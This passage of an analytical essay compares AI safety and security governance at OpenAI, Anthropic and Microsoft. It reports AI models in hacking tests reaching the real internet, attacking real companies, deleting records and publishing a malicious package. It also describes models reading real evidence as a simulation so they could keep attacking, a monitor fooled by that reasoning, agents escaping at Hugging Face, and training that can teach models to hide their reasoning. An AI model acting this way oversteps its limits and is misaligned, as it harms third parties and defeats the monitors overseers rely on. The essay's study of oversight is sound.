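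The timing of the Preparedness team's reported end looked bad. In August, Brockman wrote that the Hugging Face incident showed OpenAI had underestimated its models' ability to carry out real cyberattacks, according to The Next Web's *Greg Brockman says OpenAI underestimated its own models’ cyber skills*. Estimating that ability was part of Preparedness's job. The break-in came before the team's reported end, so losing the team cannot have caused the break-in. The order of events also does not show why OpenAI reorganised. It might have done so because the estimates were wrong, because it was preparing to sell shares to the public, or because the July merger had left two sets of managers doing similar work.

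### Safety inside research

Chen's case for the July merger was largely about speed. Chen wrote in the memo that OpenAI was training models much more often and releasing them after shorter cycles, which made safety work harder to coordinate. Chen wanted safety staff to be involved earlier and more directly in decisions about models, products and launches. This argument is strong when release cycles are short, because a team that first sees a model a few days before launch can do little except object, and by then customers may be waiting.

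When OpenAI dissolved its Superalignment team in 2024, several AI safety experts told The Information that keeping the team apart from other researchers might have been a mistake, because separation can create conflict between the two groups.

Critics argue in The Next Web's *OpenAI has folded safety into research again* that a safety team inside research has less power to delay research's own products. Glaese is now responsible for making research progress and for recognising when that progress is unsafe. Two departments that disagree usually exchange emails, hold meetings and appeal to someone more senior, but when one executive weighs both aims alone, nobody else may learn that they conflicted.

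Critics often quote Leike, who wrote on leaving OpenAI that "safety culture and processes have taken a backseat to shiny products." But Leike co-led a separate safety team with a company cofounder, and OpenAI had publicly promised the team computing power. In *OpenAI announces new safety board after angering employees* (Morris, 2024), Leike describes a long disagreement with OpenAI's leaders over the company's core priorities. His criticism is evidence that even a separate team can lose arguments with a company's leaders. A safety team will struggle wherever it sits if the chief executive's priorities are the problem.

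The Hugging Face incident is a problem both for those who want safety inside research and for those who want a separate team. Safety had been under the chief research officer for about two months when staff saw agents passing messages in May, yet the observation did not reach the people running incident response. Two months is a short trial, though, and the merger under Glaese came later. Preparedness still had its own head in July, according to Engadget's *OpenAI's head of safety is reportedly leaving as part of company reorganization*, yet the test models ran without the monitoring that OpenAI now requires. The chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, blamed that on the company underestimating what the models could do. A new reporting line would not have corrected that estimate unless it brought in people who disagreed with it.

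In the week of the merger, OpenAI released GPT-5.6 and disclosed that it showed more worrying forms of misaligned behaviour than earlier models. Safety staff had evidently found the problem. Outsiders cannot judge how much influence the safety teams had, because they cannot tell whether anyone wanted to delay the launch.

### The slowdown in August

OpenAI did slow down a month after the merger. On 18 August, it announced that it had paused about two weeks of reinforcement learning (training by trial and error) meant to prepare models for release. The Next Web's *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that the company was also holding back its largest planned training run and a significant share of work on Astra, its next model. OpenAI thought Astra might have reached "critical", the highest level of cyber ability in its Preparedness Framework,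 which sets out the safeguards required for dangerous models.

New monitoring became mandatory when training models at least as capable as Sol, one of the two models involved in the break-in. The monitoring adds roughly 20 percent to the computing required. Glaese said things were "very far" from running normally again.

This is the best evidence for integration at OpenAI. The company gave up training time and computing power while its safety chief worked inside research, and the safety chief defended the decision in public. That is at least a reason to doubt that a safety team inside research can never slow anything down.

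However, the company had just suffered a public break-in, and its own framework required it to halt development of any model at the critical level until it had specified adequate safeguards. On 25 July, experts were already saying that the escaped models seemed to have reached that level, according to *AI safety experts say OpenAI’s rogue models may mean the company has...* (Nolan, 2026). OpenAI did not answer directly when Nolan asked whether they had. The classification was open to dispute because the definition of the critical level mentions previously unknown flaws "of all severity levels", and the flaws used against Hugging Face may not have qualified.

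OpenAI has not said who made the decision in August. If Glaese or Jain recognised the danger and persuaded Chen, the merger may have helped. If Altman ordered the slowdown because of the public reaction, the safety teams' place in the organisation hardly mattered. OpenAI released Astra in early September, so any halt to that model was short. Staff may have completed the safeguards quickly, or OpenAI may have given in to pressure to launch.

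A harder test would be a launch that the head of safety wanted to delay and the head of research did not, at a time when no reporters were asking about it. The public record contains no clear example.

### The advisory group and the board committee

Two bodies are supposed to take a wider view than any one executive. One, the internal Safety Advisory Group, reviews evidence about a model's risks and recommends safeguards, and the company's leaders decide. Little is public about its membership. In 2025 a spokesperson told the newsletter Obsolete that Sandhini Agarwal had led the group for two months and was making "all of the evaluation calls" about which measures against risk were necessary. Agarwal left OpenAI in July 2026, according to Axios' *OpenAI sheds senior execs in pre-IPO refresh* (2026).

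Those judgements can matter a great deal because the rules leave room for interpretation. In February 2026, critics said that OpenAI had released GPT-5.3-Codex, a model with high cyber risk, without the required safeguards against misalignment. OpenAI replied that its framework required those safeguards only if such a model could also work independently for long periods, and that this one had not shown it could. Whoever chose that reading greatly affected the outcome without needing the power to veto a launch. Even staff could find the process hard to follow. A former employee told Obsolete, "I could never really tell what we had promised".

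OpenAI announced the Safety and Security Committee, a committee of directors, in May 2024, less than two weeks after dissolving Superalignment. Its members were Altman, the board's chair, Bret Taylor, and the directors Adam D'Angelo and Nicole Seligman. They had 90 days to review the company's safeguards and make recommendations to the full board. The committee's four members made up half of the eight-person board they were advising, and Altman was helping to review the company he ran as chief executive.

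Altman left the committee in September 2024, and OpenAI made it an independent oversight body led by Zico Kolter, a professor at Carnegie Mellon University. OpenAI said the committee could delay a release over safety concerns. These changes made the committee more independent of management, although Altman remained a director.

In October 2025 OpenAI reorganised as a company, OpenAI Group PBC, controlled by a nonprofit, the OpenAI Foundation. According to the Foundation, the committee now belongs to the nonprofit's board and oversees safety and security throughout the company. The new structure includes commitments OpenAI made in connection with reviews by the attorneys general of California and Delaware, so outsiders with legal authority have at least some interest in whether the committee does its job.

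The committee also has the final say on releasing new models, including Astra, according to the Chinese news site 凤凰网's *OpenAI宣布知名AI末日论者加入董事会 安全审查持续收紧* (2026). But that authority would not have prevented the Hugging Face break-in, because the model that did most of the damage was unreleased and staff were testing it. The decisions that mattered in June and July were about whether to continue an internal test, and a committee that reviews launches would not normally see those decisions. To change them, it would also have needed authority over risky internal use.

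Paul Christiano joined the committee in September 2026. He led alignment research at OpenAI from 2017 to 2021 and later founded the nonprofit Alignment Research Center. With this background, he can question technical claims without relying on managers to explain them. He is also a non-voting observer on the company's board. The appointment could conflict with his work advising the US government on AI, so he has agreed to stay out of all OpenAI matters and all model evaluations in his government role.

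In *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board*, Christiano (2026) estimated a 4 percent risk of catastrophic loss of control of AI within a year and 15 percent within three. Christiano wrote that joining was neither an endorsement nor a criticism of OpenAI's safety practices, and that the AI industry, including OpenAI, was not on track to make the risk acceptable. A director who says this publicly is unlikely to be timid. But one member cannot stop a release if the committee decides by majority, and even a united committee can act only on the information it has.

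A letter from three dismissed employees showed another limit of the committee that October. Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni had worked on safety and alignment, and Korbak had been METR's technical contact in the Hugging Face investigation. A week after OpenAI fired them, they wrote to the Safety and Security Committee and the Safety Advisory Group, in *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, that the dismissals had made former colleagues afraid to speak. The three also responded to allegations about their contacts with outside groups and access to an executive's email, denied leaking to the press, and said they had worked within the company's norms.

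Their letter gives one side of a dispute, and the dismissals may have had nothing to do with safety warnings. But Balesni had discussed some of the disputed work with board members and senior executives, and was still dismissed. A director can listen to an employee without having any say in whether the company keeps them. If the committee had to approve the dismissal of senior safety staff, or at least review it afterwards, employees would have more reason to believe that speaking up was safe.

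The letter also asked OpenAI to keep its promise to give outside safety auditors continuing access. In November OpenAI began a pilot with four organisations, including METR and Apollo Research, to assess its models' alignment and its safeguards from inside the company (OpenAI, *Our first phase of embedded assessments*). OpenAI does not employ these assessors, so its managers have less control over their careers, although it can still end their access.

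### The Tumbler Ridge account

The disputes over OpenAI's structure mostly concern dangerous models, but in a 2025 case involving a dangerous user, the warning did reach people who could act.

In June 2025, OpenAI's automated systems flagged Jesse Van Rootselaar's ChatGPT account for "gun violence activity and planning", according to a later lawsuit. The Wall Street Journal reported that about a dozen employees discussed whether to alert the Canadian police and that management decided against it (summarised in The Decoder's *OpenAI staff debated alerting Canadian police about violent ChatGPT logs*). OpenAI closed the account, but Van Rootselaar opened a second one, which the company says it discovered only after the attack.

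In February 2026, Van Rootselaar killed eight people in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia, six of them at a school, according to the authorities. OpenAI contacted the police after the shooting. Vancouver Sun's *RCMP confirm police were contacted about Tumbler Ridge shooter’s ChatGPT* (2026) reports that OpenAI said it had considered a referral in 2025, but the activity did not meet its higher threshold for one. Altman apologised to the town in April.

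OpenAI thus had a lower threshold for closing an account than for calling the police. The difference makes sense because many people write about violence without planning any, and a needless police visit can harm someone who is ill or writing fiction. But once OpenAI closed the account, it could no longer see what the user was doing there. The closure protected OpenAI's service but left the public no better informed.

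Who made the decision is in dispute. According to The Next Web's *OpenAI knew. It chose not to call the police* (2026), some of the employees had recommended a referral and leaders overruled them. Lawsuits filed in September 2026 allege that OpenAI's Intelligence and Investigations team found a credible threat against real people, and that Chris Lehane's global affairs team, which handles public relations and policy, rejected the investigators' advice. One complaint alleges that Altman ratified the decision. The plaintiffs make the claim about Lehane's role "on information and belief", meaning they believe it but do not yet claim to know it first-hand.

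OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, told Bond (2026), in *New lawsuits claim OpenAI execs put image ahead of safety*, that Lehane had no part in the original decision and that the investigators do not report to Lehane. Kwon said that the investigators and the legal department report to Kwon himself, and that politics and public relations play no role in such decisions. These statements do not show who made the decision, or whether the reporting lines Kwon described in September 2026 were already in place in June 2025.

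The answer affects what OpenAI should have changed. If a public relations team overruled trained investigators, the company should take that team out of these decisions. If Kwon is right, investigators and managers may have applied a demanding rule. OpenAI said in April 2026 that it notifies police when conversations indicate an "imminent and credible risk" to others. A threat can be credible without being imminent, so the investigators could have been right about the danger even if the case did not meet that standard. It is unclear whether OpenAI used the same wording in 2025.

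Requiring managers to approve a referral makes the system less sensitive, as in the earlier calculation for two teams that must both agree, but it also prevents some false alarms. OpenAI's threshold produced a terrible result in this case, but a reasonable threshold can also do that. Outsiders cannot judge whether it was unreasonable in general because OpenAI has not published how many similar accounts its staff reviewed, how many they referred or how often those referrals proved useful.

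OpenAI changed its rule on police referrals, and by late February 2026 it was saying that recent policy changes would have sent Van Rootselaar's messages to the police, according to the Centre for Media, Technology and Democracy's *OpenAI says recent policy changes would have flagged Tumbler Ridge shooter’s messages* (2026). The company made that judgement knowing the outcome of the case, and nobody can say whether a police visit in June 2025 would have prevented an attack eight months later. Still, the change addressed the point at which the warning had stopped, whereas moving the investigators to another executive would have helped only if that executive had been willing to contact the police.

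## Anthropic: a responsible officer, a board and a trust

Anthropic publishes much of its structure, whereas outsiders have to piece together OpenAI's from memos and press reports. One document makes a single officer responsible for Anthropic's main safety policy and sets out what the company's directors and an outside trust get to see. It is fairly clear about who approves a model but barely covers tests in progress. In 2026 Anthropic discovered that four such tests had gone wrong without anyone noticing.

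### The officer and the chief executive

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) is a voluntary framework for managing catastrophic risks from AI. Version 3.4 took effect on 8 July 2026. Under this version, a responsible scaling officer approves decisions to develop or deploy models, reviews major contracts and makes sure the safety work has enough resources. The officer also interprets the policy where it is unclear, proposes changes to it and receives reports of violations.

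Every three to six months the company publishes a risk report on its models. Staff specialists draft it, and colleagues look for weaknesses. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), from August, also includes a review by the company's model Claude. The officer and the chief executive, Dario Amodei, then decide whether the assessment is good enough and what it means for development and release.

Anthropic does not say what happens if the officer and the chief executive disagree. If both must approve, either can veto a dangerous model. If the chief executive makes the final decision, the officer can only advise against it.

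Jared Kaplan, a co-founder and the chief science officer, took over the post in 2024 from another co-founder, Sam McCandlish, who was chief technology officer, according to AI Productivity. Kaplan still held it in December 2025, according to AIWI's *Anthropic Publishes Their (Partial) Whistleblowing Policy* (2025). The July 2026 policy does not name the holder.

Kaplan understands the science and, as a founder, can speak to Amodei as a peer and would be hard to dismiss. A compliance chief hired from outside with the same formal powers might find it much harder to refuse a launch. But Kaplan is not independent. He presumably owns a large stake in the company, and as chief science officer he has to judge research that he helped to direct. Anthropic's policy bars anyone with a financial interest in the company from acting as an outside reviewer, so he would probably not qualify as one.

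The officer's range of duties makes this worse, because the same person carries out the policy, decides what it means and hears complaints about how well it is working. Version 3.4, for example, changed the threshold for AI that automates AI research. Anthropic will not treat the threshold as crossed if AI tools greatly speed up research but other factors slow it down, so that overall progress stays level. The reason for the change is sensible, since the company wants to catch the start of runaway self-improvement. But the officer and the chief executive, who propose such changes, also apply the threshold.

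### What the board and the trust can do

The Long-Term Benefit Trust is a body of outsiders whose main power is to choose directors. Morley, Berger and Simmerman, who had advised Anthropic on the arrangement as outside lawyers, explained in *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (2023) that the trust would gain the right over time to elect a majority of the board. Directors appointed by the trust became a majority in April 2026, when Vas Narasimhan joined the board, according to a company announcement quoted by Kingston.

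The trust gained a more direct role in safety that month. Under version 3.2 of the policy, the trust may request an external review of a risk report and must approve the reviewers, and the company must brief it regularly (Anthropic, 2026). Before that, the trust had no formal way to get a second opinion on a risk report.

The chief executive and the officer ordinarily make their decision without approval from the board or the trust, then send both bodies the risk report, their decision and the internal criticism. The board and the trust must both approve the report, however, if a major role in the decision to go ahead is played by the argument that the company's models add little danger because competitors' models are already about as dangerous. A check is useful here because every company in a race can make this argument at once. The policy does not say who decides whether the argument played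 a major role. Presumably the chief executive and the officer, who would be making the argument, will judge this first.

The exception has mattered more since February 2026, when version 3.0 of the policy left an officer who wants to stop a project with weaker written grounds for doing so. GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* recounts that earlier versions committed Anthropic to pause development if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before its models reached the next level of capability. Version 3.0 makes narrower promises. For its most capable models, Anthropic will delay work as needed if it has a clear lead, or if it has strong evidence that its competitors can contain catastrophic risk and it has not yet matched them in doing so. It may pause at other times but has not promised to. Anthropic argues that a careful company that stops alone may leave the least careful ones to set the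 pace.

The rules can also change quickly. Five versions took effect between February and July 2026. The board must approve each change but only has to consult the trust.

An external review is compulsory only when a report covers a model that has crossed the threshold for automated AI research and the public version leaves out important information. The officer, the chief executive, the board and the trust can each decide that the second condition is met, so it is easy to trigger, like the rule that lets either of two teams stop work. But the first condition depends on the company's own conclusion about its model, so compulsory reviews may be rare. This makes the trust's power to request a review anyway useful.

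The trust's independence has limits too. In October, Anthropic filed its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) to prepare for selling shares to the public. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, concluded from the filing that the founders will largely run the company through a special share, and that they and the employees together can overrule the trust. If so, an officer who is a founder belongs to the group that can overrule the trust, which is one of the officer's overseers.

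Mowshowitz also thought the trust looked like a good governance body but not an AI safety body. Ben Bernanke, one of its newer members and a former chair of the US Federal Reserve, has run an institution through a crisis, but he would have to rely on others to judge whether a model's behaviour was alarming. Another trustee, Tino Cuéllar, joined in January 2026 and later stepped down to work for Anthropic. Nothing suggests that the prospect of a job affected Cuéllar's judgement, but a waiting period would prevent the same question from arising about future trustees.

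Amodei, the chief executive, announced the company's most visible halt, though the officer, the board or the trust may have pressed for it. *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* (Eadicicco, 2026) reported the company's announcement on 30 November that it had paused the general release of new advanced models so that safety and security measures could keep up. Mowshowitz had read the October filing to mean that Anthropic would not slow down unless the whole industry did, and the pause is at least partly evidence against that reading. But *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) called the company's measures voluntary first steps that it hopes to formalise over time. Until it does, Amodei could also decide to end a pause that depends on his judgement.

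### Reporting a breach of the policy

Anthropic published its procedure for reporting breaches of the policy in December 2025. AIWI, a group that campaigns for AI companies to publish such procedures, explained how it worked. Staff could report anonymously through an outside service called NAVEX. Reports went to the responsible scaling officer, and reports about the officer went to the company's president, Daniela Amodei. This was a weak point because she is a co-founder, like the officer, and the sister of a third co-founder, Dario Amodei. The route did not include an outside director.

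Anthropic revised the procedure in February 2026 and published the new version in March. It added more channels and a way to ask informally whether something might be a breach. Under the July policy, a report now takes the following course:

1. The employee chooses who receives it. The options include the officer and at least one executive who does not report to the officer.
2. If the report concerns the officer's conduct, at least one recipient must be a member of the board.
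3. The company investigates promptly, corrects the problem if the report is substantiated, and documents the result.
4. The board hears promptly if a substantiated report involves a material safety risk. It hears about all other reports, substantiated or not, in quarterly updates.

The second step fixes most of the earlier problem, but the policy specifies only "a member of the Board", so an executive who also sits on the board would satisfy it.

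No matching rule covers complaints about the chief executive. An employee who thinks Amodei has broken the policy can tell the officer or another executive, who presumably works for him. If they investigate and find nothing, the board will not learn of the complaint until the next quarterly update, which could be three months away. At OpenAI, about half that time passed between the first warning and the Hugging Face break-in. Anthropic could make a small change and send complaints about the officer or the chief executive straight to a director appointed by the trust.

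The procedure also covers only suspected breaches of this policy. An engineer who noticed that a hacking test had a live internet connection might reasonably have thought it was a fault to fix rather than a breach to report. The informal inquiry route might help in such cases.

People may hesitate to use any internal channel. AIWI cites US Securities and Exchange Commission figures in which 95 percent of documented retaliation cases involved people who had first reported internally. About 75 percent of successful whistleblowers had also reported internally first. The two figures probably describe different populations, but if they described the same one, people who reported internally would be about six times as likely to suffer retaliation as those who did not. Some of the gap arises because an employer cannot punish someone for a report it never hears about. Anonymity should reduce the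 danger, but it offers little protection when only three people could have known the information reported.

Staff also need enough information to notice problems worth reporting. Anthropic used to promise that all staff with regular clearance would see the complete risk reports. Since July it has promised the complete version to at least 200 employees and a lightly redacted one to the rest, because some of the material is too sensitive to share throughout a growing company. Having fewer readers helps security by reducing possible leaks, but it hurts safety by leaving fewer people who might spot a mistake.

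### What the security team could command

The hardening effort of April 2026 is the clearest example of a security team at an AI developer getting the changes it wanted. The team had concluded that Anthropic's exposure was growing faster than its defences. Mythos was capable enough to attract well-funded attackers, and staff were running autonomous agents on a scale the old access controls were not built for.

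Besides reassigning product engineers, Anthropic moved some researchers from model training to safeguards and security, and product teams stopped developing most new features. Each team had to meet strict exit criteria before it could return to its earlier work. Most had done so by early summer.

Anthropic made these sacrifices before it had any incident to explain, whereas OpenAI's slowdown in August followed a public break-in. Anthropic's sacrifices are therefore better evidence that safety work can prevail over competing priorities there. They are weaker evidence about reporting lines. Anthropic credits the security team with directing the effort but does not say who approved it. A head of security cannot normally reassign 150 engineers who work for someone else, so Amodei or another senior executive presumably agreed. With that backing, the team might have done just as well from a different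 place in the organisation.

Anthropic also froze all changes to its production training tasks for about a month that spring. Staff had been producing tasks faster than they could check them. They had also found that some training runs had accidentally rewarded or penalised models for the content of their chain of thought, which can teach a model to hide its reasoning. During the freeze, staff flagged more than 10 percent of the tasks as faulty. Each repaired task needed a new certification before a training run could use it again. This restart rule is stricter than the one OpenAI seems to have applied on 7 July.

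Neither effort dealt properly with tests run by outside partners. Anthropic watched some high-risk evaluations live, but it generally ran only automated reviews of a sample of transcripts afterwards. One partner, Irregular, builds hacking tests. In April, the month the hardening effort began, a model in one of Irregular's tests got onto the open internet and attacked a real organisation.

The gap is understandable because security teams usually start by asking what an attacker could steal, and this test environment belonged to another company and contained only made-up secrets. The danger came from the model inside it, and Anthropic later acknowledged that a capable agent can be a serious threat even where there is nothing worth stealing.

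### Four tests that reached the internet

In each of the four incidents, Anthropic had asked a model to break into a fictional company's computers to find a hidden piece of text. The instructions said that the model had no internet access, but it did because of a misunderstanding between Anthropic and Irregular. The incidents involved seven runs of about 10 to 34 hours each, and neither company noticed at the time.

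Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company that shared a name with its fictional target, downloaded user data and deleted records. Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious software package on PyPI, the public repository from which programmers install most Python software. Fifteen systems installed it, and the model used credentials from one of them to get into a security company's database.

| Date in 2026 | What happened |
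|---|---|
| January | An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 breaks into outside systems |
| April | The earliest of the other three incidents takes place |
| 21 July | OpenAI discloses its part in the Hugging Face break-in |
| 23 July | Anthropic starts reviewing its tests and halts all cybersecurity evaluations |
| 24 July | Staff have identified three incidents |
| 27 July | Anthropic notifies Irregular and the affected organisations, though it cannot reach one of them |
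| 30 July | Anthropic publishes its first account |
| August | Staff find the January incident |
| 9 September | Anthropic discloses the fourth incident and calls the models' behaviour misaligned |

Anthropic began searching its evaluation transcripts only after an accident at another company, but it then responded quickly. Staff halted the evaluations on the first day, when they had seen only signs that models might have reached the internet, and by the next day they had found three incidents among 141,006 runs. The failure was that nobody had the job of searching the transcripts earlier, though some had been available for months.

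Anthropic should have notified the affected organisations sooner. It told them three days after identifying the incidents, with a weekend in between, whereas OpenAI contacted Hugging Face within about a day of its alert. The two organisations that Anthropic reached had not detected the intrusions. They had already been exposed for some time, so three more days may have made little difference, but a company whose passwords have been taken needs to know at once.

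The first search also missed some tests because the AI agent Anthropic used to find the relevant transcripts quickly overlooked a set that also had internet access. Staff came across that set while collecting material for an outside review by METR, which helped them find the January incident. Anthropic then searched about 481 million transcripts. A first pass flagged 9.2 million for Claude to review, and the search found no further case as serious as the first four.

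### From operational failure to misalignment

In July, Anthropic described the incidents as "closer to a harness and operational failure than a model alignment failure" (a harness is the software that runs a model through a test). The models had written in their reasoning that they were in a simulation, and the company largely treated that reasoning as sincere. It was also somewhat reassured that the newest model, an internal research model, stopped its attack once it identified its target as real.

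Neither judgement held up under closer study. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) restarted the models from midway through the original runs and changed the evidence they saw. Clearer evidence that the systems were real had little effect on Mythos 5's actions, and it stopped only when the proof was unambiguous. Other copies of Mythos 5 that saw the same computer outputs without the preceding context were much more likely to recognise a real system. The paper concluded that the model had interpreted evidence in ways that let it continue. In most reruns, the internal research model carried on attacking, so its original decision to stop may have been luck.

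Anthropic acknowledged that what the models wrote did not justify such strong claims about what they believed. It now calls the models' behaviour misaligned. The correction is believable because the company had little to gain from blaming its own models instead of a partner's configuration error.

The label affects when the problem counts as fixed. Closing an open connection is enough if the connection was the only cause, but if the model was also at fault, the next open connection may have the same result. In a simulation based on the incidents, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80 percent of the time. Two newer models, Claude Opus 5 and Claude Mythos 5.1, did so about 30 percent of the time.

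The rules Anthropic wrote for its testing partners in August show what safety and security staff can add to each other's work. Some are ordinary security rules. Partners should isolate the test, check the isolation before every evaluation and keep access keys outside the test environment. Others depend on knowing how models behave, and a network specialist would have little reason to think of them. Partners should confirm that each task can be solved, because agents with impossible tasks look for a way around them. They should also write "You should not access the internet" rather than "You do not have internet access", because a model told that it has no access may decide that the real websites it finds are fake.

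The two groups' tools can also give different results for the same run. Anthropic tested whether its newer monitors would have caught the incidents. A monitor that read the models' reasoning afterwards missed the Mythos 5 case because, like the model, it accepted the argument that the run was a simulation. Live monitors that can block an action caught such behaviour reliably. An investigator who had only the result from the after-the-fact monitor might have ended the investigation.

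Anthropic has not said how its safety and security staff divided the investigation, so it is unclear whether they worked together from the start. A joint team might not have been faster, since the first account took a week and the fuller assessment almost six weeks more. Anthropic was right to publish early because other developers needed the warning, but it could have given the dates and the damage in July without committing to a cause.

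METR agreed to investigate the incidents independently. Its eight-week agreement with Anthropic can be extended. The agreement covers transcripts from outside the period of the incidents and lets employees share confidential information, which makes it broader than the terms OpenAI set for its review. But the METR reviews of Anthropic published in October and November deal with other questions, and the reclassification still rests on Anthropic's own analysis. Anthropic did publish the Mythos 5 transcript, so outsiders can check the worst case themselves.

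### Outside evaluators

Those other reviews give some idea of how much METR can do. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) is based only on the August report. Anthropic had the right to veto publication or redact any part of the review, but it redacted nothing. In its Responsible Scaling Policy, Anthropic promises more freedom to reviewers who carry out a full external review. They may publish anything that is not confidential, including criticism of the company.

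Access then improved. On 15 October, Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that it had begun giving a METR team access similar to an employee's. In METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), the evaluators could state their main conclusions about risk, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence they had found most informative, to avoid helping other developers speed up their work. That is a fair concern, but the redactions mean that readers have to trust METR's judgement on the central question.

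In *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, Gyges (2026) argued that METR is not a meaningful check because it has too few staff, is too close to the company, and has no authority that Anthropic cannot revoke. METR has disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies. Gyges is right about authority, because METR cannot halt a training run or delay a release.

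METR has been willing to disagree with Anthropic in public. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) supports the company's view that the models it had on 15 July posed a low risk of catastrophe. But the reviewers thought it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold for automated AI research. A responsible scaling officer who is also a founder and a senior scientist might struggle to reach that conclusion, and especially to publish it.

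## Microsoft and Google: AI teams inside larger companies

Microsoft and Google are much older than OpenAI and Anthropic, and they sell email, cloud computing and many other products. Their AI teams work inside companies that already had large security departments, while OpenAI and Anthropic, which do little besides AI, built their safety and security teams along with the rest of the company. Microsoft is the only large AI developer whose security organisation a US government review board has examined. The review followed a 2023 intrusion in which spies read the email of senior American officials.

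### The stolen key

The Cyber Safety Review Board's *Review of the Summer 2023 Microsoft Exchange Online Intrusion* (2024) attributes the attack to Storm-0558, a hacking group linked to the Chinese government. In May and June 2023 the group got into mailboxes at 22 organisations and the accounts of more than 500 individuals. The victims included Gina Raimondo, the US commerce secretary, and Nicholas Burns, the ambassador to China. The group downloaded about 60,000 emails from the State Department alone.

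They used a signing key, a secret code that Microsoft's computers use to stamp the digital passes of people who have logged in. Anyone with the key can forge passes. Microsoft created this one in 2016 and intended to retire it in March 2021. It should have worked only for consumer accounts, but because of a flaw in the software that checked the passes, it also worked for the accounts of companies and government departments. Nine months after discovering the intrusion, Microsoft still did not know how the group had obtained the key.

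Microsoft's staff used to replace these consumer keys by hand. In 2021, after a major cloud outage linked to that process, the company stopped replacing them altogether, although it had not finished an automatic replacement system and had no alert to tell the responsible teams that a key was getting old. People judged on keeping a service running will tend to make the same choice, because an outage brings complaints within minutes while an old key causes no trouble until somebody steals it. A security specialist who worked with the team managing the keys but reported to someone else might have insisted on a date for resuming replacements.

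The State Department, a Microsoft customer, detected the intrusion. Its staff noticed unusual access to their mail on 15 June, and the next day a rule they had written, nicknamed "Big Yellow Taxi", raised several alerts. The rule had produced false alarms before, but staff investigated and contacted Microsoft that day. Microsoft took another ten days to realise that someone was forging passes with Microsoft's own key. The rule depended on a log that Microsoft supplied only to customers who paid for a premium service, and the British victims did not have the log. The review board recommended that cloud companies stop charging extra for such logs.

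Microsoft also left a mistake uncorrected for months. In September 2023 it published a post saying that the key had probably been stolen from a copy of a computer's memory saved after a crash. It soon realised that it had no evidence that the copy had contained the key. It admitted this to the review board in November but corrected the post only in March 2024, after repeated questions. When asked about its plans for a correction, Microsoft replied that describing them would disclose legally privileged information. Until the correction, customers could reasonably believe that Microsoft had found and fixed the flaw that allowed the theft.

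The board concluded that the intrusion was preventable and that Microsoft's security culture "was inadequate and requires an overhaul". Other cloud companies had controls that Microsoft lacked, and Microsoft had repeatedly given too little priority to security investment and risk management. The board wanted the chief executive and the directors to take direct charge of reform, publish a plan with dates and hold senior leaders accountable for it. It also suggested that Microsoft consider delaying new features until security had substantially improved, which is close to what Anthropic did in April 2026.

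None of these recommendations specified whom Microsoft's head of security should report to. The board thought the problem was what the company's leaders valued.

### Deputies inside the engineering divisions

Microsoft had announced its Secure Future Initiative in November 2023, while the review was under way. It restructured its security function the following year. In September 2024, it reported that it had appointed deputy CISOs for all its engineering divisions and some central security jobs. Cybersecurity Dive counted 13, covering product areas such as cloud computing, office software, gaming and AI. SecurityWeek's *Microsoft Names Deputy CISOs, Governance Council to Manage Security Push* adds government systems to the list.

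The deputies report directly to the CISO, Igor Tsyganskiy, according to Thurrott's *Microsoft Delivers an SFI Progress Report*. They form a Cybersecurity Governance Council, led by Tsyganskiy, that is responsible for the company's overall cyber risk, defence and compliance. TechRepublic reports that senior leaders must review the initiative's progress every week and update the board every quarter. Microsoft also tied the pay of its senior leadership team to security and made security part of every employee's performance review.

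A deputy assigned to the AI division can learn of its plans early but has a boss outside the division. If the head of engineering dislikes a warning, the deputy can still pass it to Tsyganskiy. The council can also catch problems that fall between divisions, such as the 2023 flaw. That flaw arose where Microsoft's consumer and business login systems met, so a specialist who knew only one of them could easily have missed it.

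Tying pay to security addresses a different weakness, which is that a deputy will lose many arguments if no one else in the meeting has a reason to care about security. Engineering managers are easier to persuade if a breach costs them money. But managers whose pay depends on a security score also have a reason to make the score look good, so the incentive is safer if the CISO's staff, rather than the managers, measure the results.

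Microsoft has not made clear publicly whether a deputy may halt a launch or only advise against it, or whether the division's head has any say in the deputy's appraisal. Directors receive updates only quarterly. The hackers had access to some mailboxes for at least six weeks in 2023, so a similar attack could begin and end between two updates. The weekly reviews give senior leaders a much better chance of hearing about one in time.

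There is little evidence that the new structure made Microsoft safer. The company mostly reports how much effort it has made. The April 2025 edition of Microsoft's *Securing our future* (2025) put the work so far at the equivalent of 34,000 engineers working full-time for 11 months. The November edition of *Securing our future* (2025) announced three more deputy CISO functions, for European regulation, internal operations, and partners and suppliers. The last covers a gap that matters to AI developers, since an outside firm's test environment let Anthropic's models reach the internet.

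Joyce (2024), in *Cyber Safety Review Board*, reported seeing significant effort by Microsoft to replace outdated technology and improve basic security. Joyce had served on the review board, so this is better evidence than Microsoft's own claims. But the post is dated April 2024, before Microsoft had appointed most of its deputies. The Department of Homeland Security dismissed the board's members in January 2025, which made a second official review of Microsoft unlikely.

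In July 2025 Dirk-jan Mollema, an independent security researcher, found that an old part of Microsoft's business login system did not properly check where certain tokens came from. An attacker could have used the flaw to take control of the user directory of almost any organisation that relied on the system. Microsoft fixed it within days and said it had found no sign that anyone had exploited it. The weakness was of the same general kind as the one in 2023, and again it was an outsider who found it, 20 months after the Secure Future Initiative began. A single flaw is not enough to tell whether Microsoft has fewer of them than before.

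Leadership changes make the structure's effect even harder to judge. Tsyganskiy became CISO around the time the initiative began. In February 2026 the chief executive, Satya Nadella, brought Hayete Gallot back from Google to run Microsoft's security organisation in place of Charlie Bell, who had led the initiative. Any improvement in Microsoft's record could be partly due to the deputies, the new executives or the thousands of engineers.

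### The Deployment Safety Board and the test in India

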